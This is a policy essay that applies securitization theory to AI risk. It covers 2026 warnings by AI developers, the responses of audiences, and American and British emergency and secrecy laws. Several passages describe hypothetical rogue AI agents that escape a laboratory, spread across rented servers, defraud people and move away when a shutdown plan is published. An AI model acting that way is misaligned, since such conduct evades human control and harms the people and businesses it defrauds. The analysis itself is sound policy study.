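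The hardest problem is that rivalry may cause both the national framing and the failure. Leaders who already fear each other will talk about national survival, and they will refuse to disarm whatever words they use. Other scholars also emphasize causes deeper than rhetoric. *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats* (Uchaev and Kvartalnov, 2024) finds that policy makers working within a system of separate states tend to treat global dangers as permanent. *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security* (Lewis-Jones, 2025) points to ontological security, a state's need for a stable sense of what it is. A country that sees itself as a nuclear power might therefore keep its weapons even if its leaders accepted that the weapons endanger everyone.

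Sears has a partial answer, which is that the United States and the Soviet Union were rivals both in 1946, when they failed to agree on nuclear weapons, and in 1972, when they reached an agreement on biological weapons. Rivalry alone therefore does not determine the outcome. But the two cases differ in cost and in the stability of the balance of power as well as in framing, and stability is one of his own three conditions. To show that framing matters by itself, he would need cases in which leaders changed how they described a danger while the rivalry and the costs stayed about the same.

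*Macrosecuritisation failure and technological lock-in* (2026), which builds on his work, adds two causes from the history of nuclear weapons. First, people initially disagreed about whether the weapons threatened humanity, and by the time most recognized the danger, governments had organized their defences around the weapons. Second, many people believe that nuclear weapons make major wars rarer, but that a war would be far worse if deterrence failed. The living get most of the benefit and leave much of the risk to later generations. The forum summary cautiously extends this argument to AI. If the risk looks low in each year, people who discount the future will always be tempted to take one more step, even though the total risk over many years may be high.

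Campaigners may not need to appeal to the survival of humanity. Vuori compared warnings about the end of civilization with the humanitarian arguments that led to the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, and found that the humanitarian arguments seemed to work better. This is only modest evidence, since no state with nuclear weapons has joined the treaty.

A weaker version of Sears's general point is still plausible. A leader who has told the public that China is the threat will find it harder to propose limits that depend on trusting China. But Sears did not show that a leader who instead presents AI as a threat to humanity will get an agreement.

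### Power in the name of humanity

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, dispute the idea that a framing centred on humanity is a safe alternative to a national one. They respond to a 2020 article in which Sears proposed "existential security", a policy framework that puts the survival of humankind first. They credit him with bringing an explicit theory of security into the study of existential risk, where most scholars had treated security as an obvious good. But they regard his proposal as itself a securitizing move, and they think it could justify a dangerous concentration of power.

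Hobson and Corry start with the word "humanity", which suggests one group with one interest, although people differ greatly in how much risk they create and how much they are exposed to. Powerful states have excluded whole peoples from the category and have used violence in its name. Somebody has to decide what humanity needs, and Hobson and Corry fear that it will be "a hegemonic set of interests posing as humanity". In practice this could mean a global security elite working through the existing hierarchy of states.

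Hobson and Corry's other main worry is about treating risks as threats. A threat, such as an approaching army, leads directly to harm. A risk is a condition that makes future harm possible, and there are countless such conditions. If security officials have to guard against everything that might lead to catastrophe, it is hard to say where their work should stop. Their example is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", which they think leads to global surveillance and to policing people before they commit any offence.

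An AI version is easy to imagine. To prevent an outbreak anywhere, inspectors would have to know what is running in every large data centre, including those in countries that have no advanced AI industry and had no part in creating the problem. The inspectors would need expertise that is mostly found in the United States, China and a few companies. A poor country could reasonably suspect that such a scheme would protect the leaders' advantage as well as everyone's lives. Vuori gives this suspicion some support. He observes that speakers on global security often present their claims as if no particular party had made them, and that a state that succeeds with such a claim gains standing as a leading power.

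Hobson and Corry describe a possible danger, but they do not show that framing AI as a threat to humanity has already produced it. Their argument does not favour the national framing either, since officials can also concentrate power under that framing and have less reason to consider foreigners. Still, anyone who uses Sears's thesis to recommend global emergency measures has to say who would control them, and the thesis's historical cases do not settle that question.

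### The public claims about AI

Two open letters from 2023 set the pattern for later warnings. The Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, called for a six-month pause in training AI systems and asked whether people should risk losing control of civilization. In its Statement on AI Risk, the Center for AI Safety then called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories of that statement included leading computer scientists and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

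The pause letter was a complete securitizing move because it described a threat to the survival of something valuable and proposed an exceptional remedy. The Statement on AI Risk named humanity as the thing in danger but asked only that leaders give the problem priority. That probably made it easier to sign, and easier for politicians to repeat without doing much.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) report in *AI going rogue?* that Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, echoed the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament in September 2023. The Center for AI Safety also helped to draft a Californian bill that would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm, but the governor vetoed it. Bareis and colleagues see in such episodes a narrative of catastrophe that is already shaping policy and locking in political choices.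 Separately, their review of 81 academic papers on the subject found many bold claims with little support. As further examples of political influence, they cite the appointment of Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and leading voice on AI safety, to chair a European Commission working group on a code of practice for general-purpose AI, and the ties of the investors Peter Thiel and Marc Andreessen to Vice President JD Vance. They call Donald Trump's alliance with Elon Musk, who in 2014 described AI as "our biggest existential threat", perhaps the most striking example. These examples suggest that people who talk about existential risk had gained access and influence, but none of them shows an audience accepting exceptional measures.

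The claims of 2026 came from people closer to the technology. More than 1,000 researchers and engineers at frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter dated July 2026. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Future of National Security*, quote its warning of a real risk that development "rapidly accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". The quoted passage describes a general loss of control and does not mention an enemy state.

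Dario Amodei's essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" followed on 12 September. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (ANI, 2026) lists the three steps he proposed: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed itself to the outside evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Outside evaluation is ordinary good governance, but an agreement among competitors to slow down is more unusual, since it might break competition law without special permission. Amodei's botnet forecast did not concern extinction, but his remedy was international and he did not ask for an American victory.

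On 23 September, Altman and Amodei told the United Nations Security Council in a briefing that AI could be a risk to all, according to the Associated Press report *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (2026). The Council is the nearest thing to a formal audience for a claim on behalf of humanity. A briefing does not oblige it to act, but it can order binding measures when it finds a threat to international peace, and each of Sears's three great powers can veto them.

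These speakers warn about systems their own companies are building, and this gives them some of their authority. Amodei and Altman know what their unreleased models can do, and after the July attack they could point to incidents in their own laboratories. The signatories of the July letter also had something to lose by criticizing their employers' pace. But a warning can also help a company by advertising the power of its products or encouraging rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. It can make the danger sound like a force of nature, which takes attention away from the people who chose to build the systems.

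AI developers also differ from most securitizing actors because they directly control part of the threat. A developer can stop training its own models, whereas a minister who warns of invasion cannot call off the foreign army. OpenAI did not need any government's permission to end its work on the research model behind most of the July attack. An executive who asks the world for restraint can therefore expect people to ask why the company doesn't begin alone. The usual reply is that a competitor would take the lead and the danger would remain. This argument is serious, but states also make it against disarming first.

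### How the audiences answered

Axios reported in *Trump says a strong, smart president is the only 'guardrail' AI needs* (2026) that President Trump had rejected guardrails within days of Amodei's essay. In late September he said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", as CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI. That day he also signed an accord with six technology companies on internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and unenforceable in court. In October he named the head of a new Super Intelligence Force.

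Trump's refusal matters more than most because no American pause or treaty could go far without the president. But he may have refused without accepting the rival claim that the nation will perish unless it wins a race. A president can decline to slow an industry simply because he wants growth. Sears's two accounts of security leave out the possibility that a government does not treat the issue as a matter of survival at all.

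Members of Congress responded to the July attack mainly with oversight. Andy Ogles, a Republican, and Delia Ramirez, a Democrat, asked OpenAI for a briefing on behalf of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity. Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry (Axios, *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*, 2026). A group of state attorneys general told OpenAI to preserve its records. These are the steps politicians take after a serious accident or a suspected offence. They may lead to new laws, but none of them gave officials new powers.

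The agreement between the United States and China appears to be the best evidence for acceptance. On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, Washington announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", with a further exchange due by November (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could be very useful in an outbreak, because American officials might need Chinese help to shut down servers in China, and each side would want to know that the agents were not the other's weapon.

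But rivals also set up hotlines when each regards the other as the main danger, as Washington and Moscow did in 1963. The United States and China did not use the same name for their talks, which the Chinese statement called the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". A stronger sign that they see a shared threat would be a verifiable limit that both accepted on their own AI development.

Chinese leaders already have language for making claims on behalf of humanity. Vuori quotes Xi's 2021 statement that "No global problem can be solved by any one country alone" and examines Xi's slogan of a shared future for humankind. Vuori argues that China's global security language helps it keep a consistent self-image while its position among the major powers changes. This language may be sincere and still serve a national purpose, so it is weak evidence of what Beijing would give up.

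National security practitioners seem more worried than the president's answer suggests. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues surveyed 111 of them for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, between 30 April and 15 July 2026. When the respondents ranked the threats that AI poses to American national security, 72 per cent put misuse by adversaries in their top three, compared with 39 per cent for humans gradually ceding agency to AI. They were thus most concerned about threats from human enemies, as one might expect from their work.

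The respondents did not dismiss loss of control, however. Their median estimate of the chance that AI will operate outside human control within ten years was 33 per cent, and the middle half of estimates ranged from 15 to 75 per cent. One in four put the chance of a global catastrophe caused by AI by 2050 at 10 per cent or more. Of those who answered both questions, 61 per cent thought the risk of catastrophe was already at or above the level they found acceptable. They disagreed about what to do. Some stressed winning the competition, while others wanted to move resources into arms control even if that meant losing some capability.

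The institute recruited respondents through professional networks, and 93 per cent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy, so the sample probably overrepresents people who take the subject seriously. The Future of Life Institute, which had called for the pause in 2023, supported the survey. But the last answers came in the day before Hugging Face disclosed the July attack, so respondents were not reacting to that news. The survey is fair evidence that many people in defence and intelligence find the danger believable, though they may not agree that it justifies breaking ordinary rules.

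The same gap appears among the general public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of May 2023, 61 per cent of Americans said that AI could threaten humanity's future. Surveys on nuclear war suggest that people who give this answer may still not treat the threat as a priority. *My new article on how x-risky technology gets locked in* summarizes surveys in which many Americans and Russians thought nuclear war had a sizable chance of killing them, yet most did not name it among their country's biggest problems. Howard Schuman and his colleagues found in 1986 that people saw nuclear war as a worry for the distant future and one they could do nothing about. A warning about superintelligence invites the same reaction, though an outbreak of rogue agents that empties bank accounts might not.

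By early October 2026, nobody had won acceptance for exceptional measures in the name of humanity. The pause letter of 2023 and Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown were only securitizing moves. The July letter and the Security Council briefing also warned of danger, but neither is known to have won anyone exceptional powers. The Statement on AI Risk gained more acceptance, but for a weaker request, that governments treat the risk as important. Amodei had more success within the industry. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to match the commitment on outside evaluators, and Elon Musk posted that Amodei was right. Their agreement could change how some companies behave, but it could not authorize a government to stop the others.

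The public claim that rogue agents threaten the nation's survival had not clearly succeeded either. Judging by leaders' public statements, AI in 2026 resembled climate change in Vuori's account, in that very grave language accompanied mostly ordinary measures. Officials can also gain powers through orders and budgets without first making a persuasive speech.

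## Whether security treatment must bring secrecy and emergency powers

The founding texts of securitization theory treat secrecy and emergency powers as possible results of securitization, though many readers expect them to follow whenever an audience accepts that something threatens its survival. *Digital Disaster, Cyber Security, and the Copenhagen School* (Hansen and Nissenbaum, 2009) summarizes the 1998 book's view that governments deal with a securitized issue at an accelerated pace and in ways that may violate normal legal and social rules. The book's examples of such violations include secrecy, conscription, special taxes and limits on otherwise secure rights. A government could therefore securitize rogue agents without doing all of these things. Critical Legal Thinking observes that the measures depend on the threat, and that a country would not respond to tariffs as it would to an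 invasion. Thierry Balzacq's later definition, quoted in *‘Securitization’ revisited*, drops the separation between normal and exceptional politics and requires only a customised policy to block the threat.

### Speed, secrecy, suspended rules and executive control

The usual expectation combines four changes. Officials act faster than normal, conceal what they are doing and set aside rules that would otherwise bind them, while decisions move from legislatures and courts to the executive. Each change has happened largely without the others:

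- The British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act 2020 in six days, but it debated the bill in public, and the House of Commons could vote every six months on whether to keep the temporary powers.
- From 2006 to 2015 the NSA secretly collected the phone records of millions of Americans, without any hurry. Judges on a closed court renewed the orders about every ninety days.
- In March 2020 the highest courts of many American states suspended jury trials and filing deadlines. They did so by public order, and the decision stayed with judges.
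- President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and every president since has renewed it. The sanctions give the executive great power over trade, under a published law and with no particular urgency.

The four changes can still be related despite these examples. Secrecy makes it easier to break a rule because fewer people can object, and haste favours a president over a legislature that has to assemble and debate. But anyone who predicts all four for an outbreak of rogue agents needs a reason for each.

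There is a strong case for acting quickly, since software can copy itself in minutes. There is also a case for keeping an operation secret until it is over, because agents with web access could read a published plan to shut down their servers and move elsewhere first. Secrecy about how the agents behave is much harder to justify, because the cloud companies that host them and the banks they defraud would need to know what to look for.

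### Security as routine, as risk and as fast lawmaking

Scholars around the French political sociologist Didier Bigo, often called the Paris School, doubt that research on security should focus on emergencies. *Security Practices* (Balzacq, Basaran et al. 2010), which Bigo co-wrote, argues that the Copenhagen School pays too much attention to what politicians say. It focuses on people who manage danger for a living, such as police officers, soldiers, intelligence analysts and border guards, and on their databases, technologies and habits. It finds that these professionals often justify their work by appealing to freedom, democracy and the natural order of things, without any language of emergency.

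Balzacq and colleagues' main historical example is the division of labour between police, who kept order at home, and soldiers, who fought abroad. This division was fairly clear during the Cold War, but since the 1970s police forces have increasingly worked across borders, while armies have joined the fight against terrorism at home. Balzacq and colleagues attribute this more to competition between agencies than to any dramatic change in crime or violence. They also argue that once soldiers take on domestic counter-terrorism, things do not go back to how they were after the exceptional moment has passed.

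In *The Future Perfect of Suspicion and Prediction as a Dispositive of Security*, Bigo (2024) describes how these professionals draw up lists to separate the good from the bad, predict what the people on the lists will do, and then punish or restrain them in advance. He dismisses warnings that AI will replace humanity, which he thinks serve to continue existing practices of power, though he considers some other catastrophe scenarios well founded. He asserts this more than he argues for it. The incidents of 2026 do not prove those warnings right, but they make it harder to treat dangerous AI systems as mere rhetoric.

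His sequence still suggests what governments might do about rogue agents. Cloud companies would check the identity of everyone who rents a server, agencies would share lists of suspicious accounts, and software would score new customers by their resemblance to past offenders. Customers from distrusted countries might find it hard to rent any computing power. None of this would require a declared emergency, and most of it would outlast the outbreak. The Paris School is probably right that an observer who waits for a presidential proclamation would miss these changes. But almost any routine can count as a security practice, so it is hard to imagine a government response that would prove the school's account wrong.

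Olaf Corry also expects lasting measures, but for a different reason. In *Securitisation and 'riskification'*, Corry (2012) responds to writers who regard risk as the new security, meaning that exceptional measures become permanent and apply to merely possible dangers. He argues that riskification is distinct from securitization because it deals with the conditions that make a harm possible instead of the direct cause, and that it has its own advantages and dangers. In an outbreak, the direct cause would be the agents already at large. The conditions would include poorly protected copies of models, servers that anyone can rent anonymously, and tests that developers run with the safeguards turned off. If officials riskified the problem, they would set security standards for developers, require safety margins and monitor compliance for years. These measures would have no obvious end date because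 there would be no enemy to defeat.

The response to climate change gives this account some support, since grave language has mostly accompanied ordinary measures. *Politics for the day after tomorrow* (2012) argues that this happened because the politics of apocalypse combines the logics of security and risk. But the climate changes over decades, whereas a population of agents that doubled every week would leave little time for piecemeal policy. Riskification seems a better guide to the years before and after an outbreak than to the outbreak itself.

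Claudia Aradau argued that securitization is inherently bad for democracy because it necessarily makes fast-tracked decisions part of how institutions work and turns some people into enemies. In *Is securitization a 'negative' concept?*, Paul Roe (2012) replies that this argument relies on a contestable reading of securitization and on a fixed idea of security taken from Carl Schmitt, the German jurist who defined the sovereign as whoever decides on the exception. If Roe is right, a legislature could respond to an outbreak by debating a law openly and passing it within days, with an expiry date and regular votes on renewal.

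The Coronavirus Act had these features, and it also shows their limits. The Commons completed every stage of the bill in one day, without a formal vote. The Crown Prosecution Service later reviewed the charges police had brought under the Act's powers over potentially infectious people and found every one was wrong. Open lawmaking allowed others to discover the mistake, but members might have prevented it if they had had more than a day to consider the bill. Aradau's point about enemies is weaker here because rogue agents are not a group of people. Officials could still treat the customers of a particular cloud company, or the citizens of a country where the agents ran, as suspects.

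### What happened with cyber security

Rogue agents would act through computer networks, so cyber security is the closest precedent. The 1998 book treated the Pentagon's warnings about hackers as an attempted securitization with little effect on other security issues. By 2009 Hansen and Nissenbaum thought the attempt had succeeded. They cited President Clinton's 1996 commission on critical infrastructure, cyber security's prominence in the Department of Homeland Security, President Bush's 2003 national strategy and a NATO-backed defence centre in Estonia. These are fairly ordinary measures, and by the 1998 book's test they are weak evidence that anyone had agreed to suspend the rules. If cyber security was still securitized, it happened mainly through new offices and strategies, without emergency rule.

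Hansen and Nissenbaum identify three patterns that are especially marked in cyber security. The first is hypersecuritization, Buzan's word for a tendency to exaggerate threats and respond excessively. They drop the idea of exaggeration because it assumes that someone can measure the true threat. They use the word for claims that one failure would spread almost instantly through everything that depends on the network, so that banks, transport, power and the armed forces all break down together. Because no such disaster had happened, speakers could be accused of exaggerating, but it was also difficult for anyone to rule the disaster out.

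Amodei's botnet warning follows this pattern, although he could point to the July attack, while earlier speakers had to rely on analogies such as an "electronic Pearl Harbor". This pattern would create the strongest pressure for emergency powers, because a disaster that spreads in minutes leaves no time for debate.

The second pattern, everyday security practice, makes the grand scenario believable by linking it to familiar troubles such as credit card fraud. It treats ordinary people as partners in defence and as potential dangers. In its 2003 strategy, the Bush administration told each American to secure their own part of cyberspace, and FBI officials suggested licences for computer owners, like those for drivers. After an outbreak, governments might similarly ask people to report odd invoices and limit what their own AI agents can do. This would publicly impose new duties on millions of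 users and perhaps penalties on careless ones.

Hansen and Nissenbaum call the third pattern technification. Speakers present an issue as a matter for technical experts who serve a politically neutral goal. This can remove a question from public debate without formal secrecy, because few outsiders know enough to object. The response to the July attack was partly like this, since the public learned how the agents behaved mainly from OpenAI, Hugging Face and three invited researchers. In a larger outbreak, a small group of engineers might decide which servers to disconnect, and therefore whose business to sacrifice, and present that choice as a technical necessity. Hansen and Nissenbaum warn against mistaking technification for desecuritization, which would return such choices to political argument.

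They apply these ideas to the cyber attacks on Estonia in 2007. After the government moved a Soviet war memorial out of central Tallinn, attackers flooded the websites of the president, parliament, news media and the two largest banks with traffic. The defence minister called it "a national security situation", and the foreign minister blamed Russia. NATO did not treat the attacks as a military assault that would oblige the allies to defend Estonia. There was no accepted proof that the Russian state was responsible, the traffic came from hijacked computers in about 50 countries, and nobody had died. But NATO, the European Union and the Pentagon sent specialists, and over the following year NATO adopted a cyber defence policy and supported the new centre in Tallinn.

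Hansen and Nissenbaum call this at least a partial success. A government facing rogue agents would have similar trouble showing who was responsible, and the Estonian case suggests that its allies would be more likely to respond with experts and new institutions than with war powers. But this is a single case, and the damage was limited. If the attacks had shut down power stations and people had died, NATO might have responded differently.

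### A study that prefers risk management

*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence* (Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells, *Revista de Estudios Sociales*, 2025) examines which kind of security language Americans use about AI, based on 25 texts from American government bodies, technical and scientific organizations, and the media. The researchers assigned 30 codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", to passages and counted how often each code appeared and which ones appeared together. They then sorted the texts by whether they presented AI as a threat to defeat, a risk to manage or a matter for normal politics. Two texts fell into the last group.

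Two official documents show the clearest contrast. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, "regulation" made up 20.3 per cent of all codings and "militarization" 1.6 per cent. In the 2019 interim report of the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, "regulation" made up 3.3 per cent and "militarization" 10.7 per cent, and the report referred to China 696 times. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that an institution's structure and mandate influence its language. They recommend treating AI as a risk, and eventually as a matter of ordinary policy, because they think this makes lasting regulation and international agreement easier.

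The counts are reasonable evidence that American officials have used more than one kind of security language, but weaker evidence for the article's explanation of the difference. The two documents come from different institutions, but also from different years and presidencies, and one would expect a commission on national security to write about military matters. The article acknowledges that the president's politics may explain part of the difference and calls its evidence on this inconclusive. It reports no check on whether a second person would have coded the texts the same way, and some classifications are debatable. For example, it treats the Statement on AI Risk as a call for more than conventional risk management, although the statement asks only that leaders make the problem a priority.

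The study also cannot show that threat language leads to secrecy, because the framework it borrows already defines threat-based securitization as justifying "exceptional measures (secrecy, unconstrained action)". Testing the connection would require comparing what governments did after using each kind of language, and the study examined only the language. The two researchers' preference for risk management therefore rests mainly on other scholars' arguments. Both worked for the Observatory of Global Catastrophic Risks, which supported the study and has an obvious interest in policy on such risks.

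They warn that risk management can make insecurity feel permanent and encourage people to police themselves. They also accept that a national security motive can sometimes protect everyone. If the United States made developers guard their models against Chinese theft, the models would be harder for criminals to steal too. They think reporting rules for developers don't require securitization, since airlines and drug companies already follow similar rules. But they think a system in which governments register, monitor and control every AI system above a certain capability would probably require it.

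### Emergency and secrecy laws in an outbreak

What governments could actually do depends on the law. These are the main emergency and secrecy powers that American and British officials might consider in the hypothetical outbreak on rented servers:

| Law | Who may use it, and when | What it permits | Main limits | Reach over the rented servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National Emergencies Act (1976) | The president, by declaring a national emergency, which the Act does not define | Use of emergency powers in other laws, which the president must name | Public proclamation; yearly renewal; Congress can end it by a law, subject to veto | None by itself |
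| International Emergency Economic Powers Act, or IEEPA (1977) | The president, after declaring an emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat with a substantial foreign source | Blocking or regulating property and transactions in which foreigners have an interest | Exemptions for personal communications and informational materials | Partial, through foreign customers, payments and hosting companies |
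| Defense Production Act (1950) | The president and departments acting for him, to promote national defence, including the protection of critical infrastructure | Priority for government orders, demands for information, supervised agreements between competitors | Congress has to keep renewing most of the Act; no general power to close a business | Indirect, through computing capacity and customer information |
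| Communications Act (1934), section 706 | The president, on proclaiming war or a threat of war for wired networks, or a national emergency for radio | Closing communications facilities or taking control of them | Compensation for owners; powers over wired networks end within six months of the war or threat | Possible in the United States, but untested |
| CISA emergency directives | The Homeland Security Secretary, acting through CISA, when a substantial threat faces an agency's information security | Orders to civilian federal agencies to disconnect or repair systems | No authority over military, intelligence or purely private systems | Only servers that a civilian agency uses or a contractor runs for it |
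| Classification under Executive Order 13526 (2009) | Authorized officials, when disclosure could reasonably damage national security | Restricting access to information | The government must own or control the information, or have had it produced; no classification to hide crimes or embarrassment | None |
| Civil Contingencies Act (2004), part 2 | The King on ministers' advice, or a senior minister if that would take too long, when an emergency threatens serious damage and existing law may not suffice | Regulations almost as powerful as an Act of Parliament, including seizure and destruction of property | Proportionality; approval by Parliament within seven days of receiving them; expiry after 30 days; no changes to the Human Rights Act | Yes within the United Kingdom, but not abroad |

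The legal conditions for emergency powers give officials a reason to describe an outbreak in particular ways. IEEPA requires a threat from a foreign source, and the power to close wired networks requires a war or the threat of one. Agents that escaped from an American laboratory and work for nobody meet neither condition. A president who wanted these powers would have a legal motive to emphasize the agents' use of servers abroad or to suggest that a hostile government was involved. British ministers would have less need to blame an enemy, because a serious disruption of communications or of the supply of money can qualify as an emergency. Invoice fraud by a few thousand agents would fall well short of that, but an attack on the payment system might qualify. No government has yet used the emergency powers in part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act, even during the coronavirus pandemic.

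An American president can easily declare an emergency, and Congress has difficulty ending one. In 2019 Congress voted twice to end President Trump's emergency over the Mexican border, and he vetoed both resolutions. But the law that concentrates power most in the president also requires him to act openly, by sending each declaration to Congress and publishing it.

IEEPA is poorly suited to use against software agents. Agents have no nationality and cannot legally own anything, so officials would have to act against the foreigners who own the servers or whose names are on the accounts. In January 2021 Trump used the Act to order rules requiring American cloud companies to verify their foreign customers, and the Commerce Department proposed such rules in 2024. Agents with stolen American identities could avoid that check. Courts have also read the Act narrowly. They blocked restrictions on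 TikTok in 2020, partly because of the Act's exemption for informational materials, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the Act does not authorize tariffs.

The Defense Production Act would be more useful for organizing a response than for stopping the agents. The Biden administration used it in 2023 to require developers to report on their most powerful models. The Act also gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they follow a voluntary agreement under government supervision. This protection might remove one obstacle to Amodei's proposed slowdown, if a president were willing to argue that slowing down promotes national defence.

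Congress wrote section 706 for the radio, telegraph and telephone networks of the 1930s and 1940s, and no president has used it against the internet. A cloud company could argue in court that a data centre is not a communications facility. Closing networks would also cut off hospitals, banks and the engineers trying to remove the agents.

CISA has shown that it can act quickly in public. In December 2020, after Russian hackers compromised network software made by SolarWinds, CISA ordered federal civilian agencies to disconnect the affected products and published the order immediately. It had no authority to order a private bank to do the same.

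Officials can classify information without an emergency. For instance, the threshold that determines which AI models Executive Order 14409 covers is classified. Officials generally cannot classify a developer's message logs unless the government owns or controls the logs, although atomic energy law makes some privately produced information secret. Classifying findings about an outbreak would not stop any agents, and it could delay the cloud companies' engineers, because few of them have security clearances.

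Much of the domestic work would need no emergency power either. A cloud company can close a fraudulent account under its own terms of service, and a judge can order it to preserve or hand over evidence. American judges can also issue warrants that let the FBI enter hacked computers remotely. The FBI needed such a warrant in April 2021 to remove malicious code from hundreds of private computers running Microsoft's email software, which it did quickly and without asking the owners first. The court kept the warrant sealed for a short time, until the Justice Department announced the operation.

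The servers abroad would be the hardest to reach. American officials could ask foreign police for help, threaten hosting companies with sanctions or turn to the Pentagon. Since 2018 American law has treated clandestine military operations in cyberspace as traditional military activity, which exempts them from the presidential approval that covert action requires. The defence secretary must notify the congressional defence committees of a sensitive operation within 48 hours, but does not have to tell the public. The most secret part of the response could therefore go ahead under existing law, without anyone declaring an emergency.

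## Why a security framing might favour defence and intelligence agencies over regulators

The Pentagon could disable rented servers abroad in secret under existing law, and no regulator could. In an outbreak, a president who wanted quick results might therefore turn to the Pentagon first and then leave it in charge of much else. This worry is part of a broader argument that treating rogue AI as a threat to survival would strengthen the defence and intelligence agencies at the expense of safety regulators:

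1. A threat to survival calls for bodies that can act fast and in secret.
2. Defence and intelligence agencies already have the clearances, budgets, technical staff and legal authority to do so.
3. They also control classified information, so outsiders cannot easily challenge their judgments.
4. Authority and money therefore move to them and away from civilian regulators.

### From a threat to a transfer of power

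Only part of the response to an outbreak would require speed and secrecy. Armed forces and spy agencies are organized for operations such as shutting down hundreds of servers at once. Finding out why a developer lost control of its agents, and writing rules to stop it happening again, is slower work that benefits from outside criticism. Governments can give these tasks to different agencies. After the hijackings of September 2001, American forces went to war in Afghanistan, while the Federal Aviation Administration, a civilian regulator, required airlines to fit stronger cockpit doors. There must therefore be another reason why the agency that runs the operation would also get the slower work.

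One reason is that a government in a hurry uses the organizations it has, because a new one takes years to build and a security clearance can take months. Intelligence agencies also have far more money. For 2024, Congress gave the American agencies about $106 billion and allowed up to $10 million for the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called.

But a large budget does not guarantee expertise in frontier models. The NSA employs many mathematicians and hackers, but the people who best understand these models mostly work for the companies that build them. After the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI held the message logs, and an intelligence agency would have had to ask OpenAI for them, much as a regulator would. The agencies' legal authority is also narrower than one might expect from their size. The NSA has broad powers to spy on foreigners, but its ordinary mandate does not let it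 order an American company to change how it tests a model.

A security agency may not want to supervise AI developers. Doing so would bring lawsuits, public hearings and blame for failures, and it might expose the agency's spying methods. In the early 1970s, for example, the US government needed an encryption standard to protect sensitive civilian data. Kostyuk and Landau (2022) explain in *Dueling over Dual_EC_DRBG* that the NSA was the obvious body to design it but did not want its techniques to become public. The government gave the task to the National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988.

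Control of classified information can weaken a regulator whether or not its staff have access. Without access, they cannot check a claim that a certain model would help an enemy disable American radar. If they do have access, they can dispute the claim in private but cannot tell the public why they disagree. An intelligence agency can therefore win the argument without making its case openly.

However, officials generally cannot classify developers' logs, and independent researchers can test many models. Secrecy also makes people trust an agency less. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt communications while government agencies held copies of the keys. The NSA had designed the encryption method and classified it, so outsiders could not check it. When NIST asked for comments on making the system a federal standard, 318 people and groups opposed it and two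 supported it, according to Kostyuk and Landau. NIST approved it anyway, but hardly anyone outside government used it.

The last step assumes that one agency can gain power only if another loses it, but alarm often strengthens several agencies at once. The NSA grew after September 2001, but Congress also created the Transportation Security Administration, a civilian agency with binding powers over airports and airlines. An outbreak might similarly persuade Congress to let CAISI compel developers to submit models for testing. A larger NSA would therefore support the argument only if regulators also lost something, such as money, staff or the freedom to decide without another agency's consent.

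### Atomic energy after the war

A security framing does not reliably favour the armed forces. In the autumn of 1945, few issues looked more like a matter of national survival than the atomic bomb, and the army already ran every part of the work, yet it did not keep control.

According to the Nuclear Museum, the War Department drafted what became the May–Johnson bill, and President Truman urged Congress on 3 October to pass it quickly. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* says that General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb programme, defended the bill in the House alongside the science administrators Vannevar Bush and James Conant. They said that the proposed commission needed sweeping powers and that only government control could prevent misuse of atomic energy. The commission of military and civilian experts would have controlled all forms of atomic energy, and breaches of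 secrecy would have carried prison terms of up to ten years (Garisto 2021, *December 1945*).

Some of the most senior scientists, including Robert Oppenheimer and Enrico Fermi, found the bill acceptable, though Oppenheimer had misgivings. Many of their colleagues in Chicago and at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, opposed it. They objected to military control of research and, according to a history from Oak Ridge's Y-12 weapons plant, wanted to share findings freely again now that the war was over. Truman withdrew his support as opposition grew. On 20 December Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill that put civilians in charge. According to Atomic Archive, Groves opposed it because he thought its security provisions were weak and the military's role too small.

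Early in 1946, Truman asked for a law on atomic energy "with utmost speed" in his *Letter to Senator McMahon Concerning a Bill for Domestic Development and Control*. But Congress argued about it until the summer, and Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August. The Act created an Atomic Energy Commission of five civilians, which took over the army's laboratories and factories at the start of 1947.

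The army thus lost formal control of the atomic bomb within eighteen months of first using it. This is strong evidence that a security framing does not automatically give authority to the armed forces. The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946* attributes the defeat of the May–Johnson bill to the argument that it gave the military too much power, an argument the scientists pressed especially hard. The scientists had more leverage than most campaigners because nobody could build bombs or reactors without people like them.

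But the May–Johnson bill also provided for civilian control, according to *United States Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an encyclopedia article, so the choice was not simply between soldiers and civilians. The military recovered some influence before the final vote. In February 1946 the public learned of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and an amendment by Senator Arthur Vandenberg soon added a Military Liaison Committee to advise the commission. If this committee objected to a decision, it could take the matter to the secretaries of war and the navy, and either could appeal to the president.

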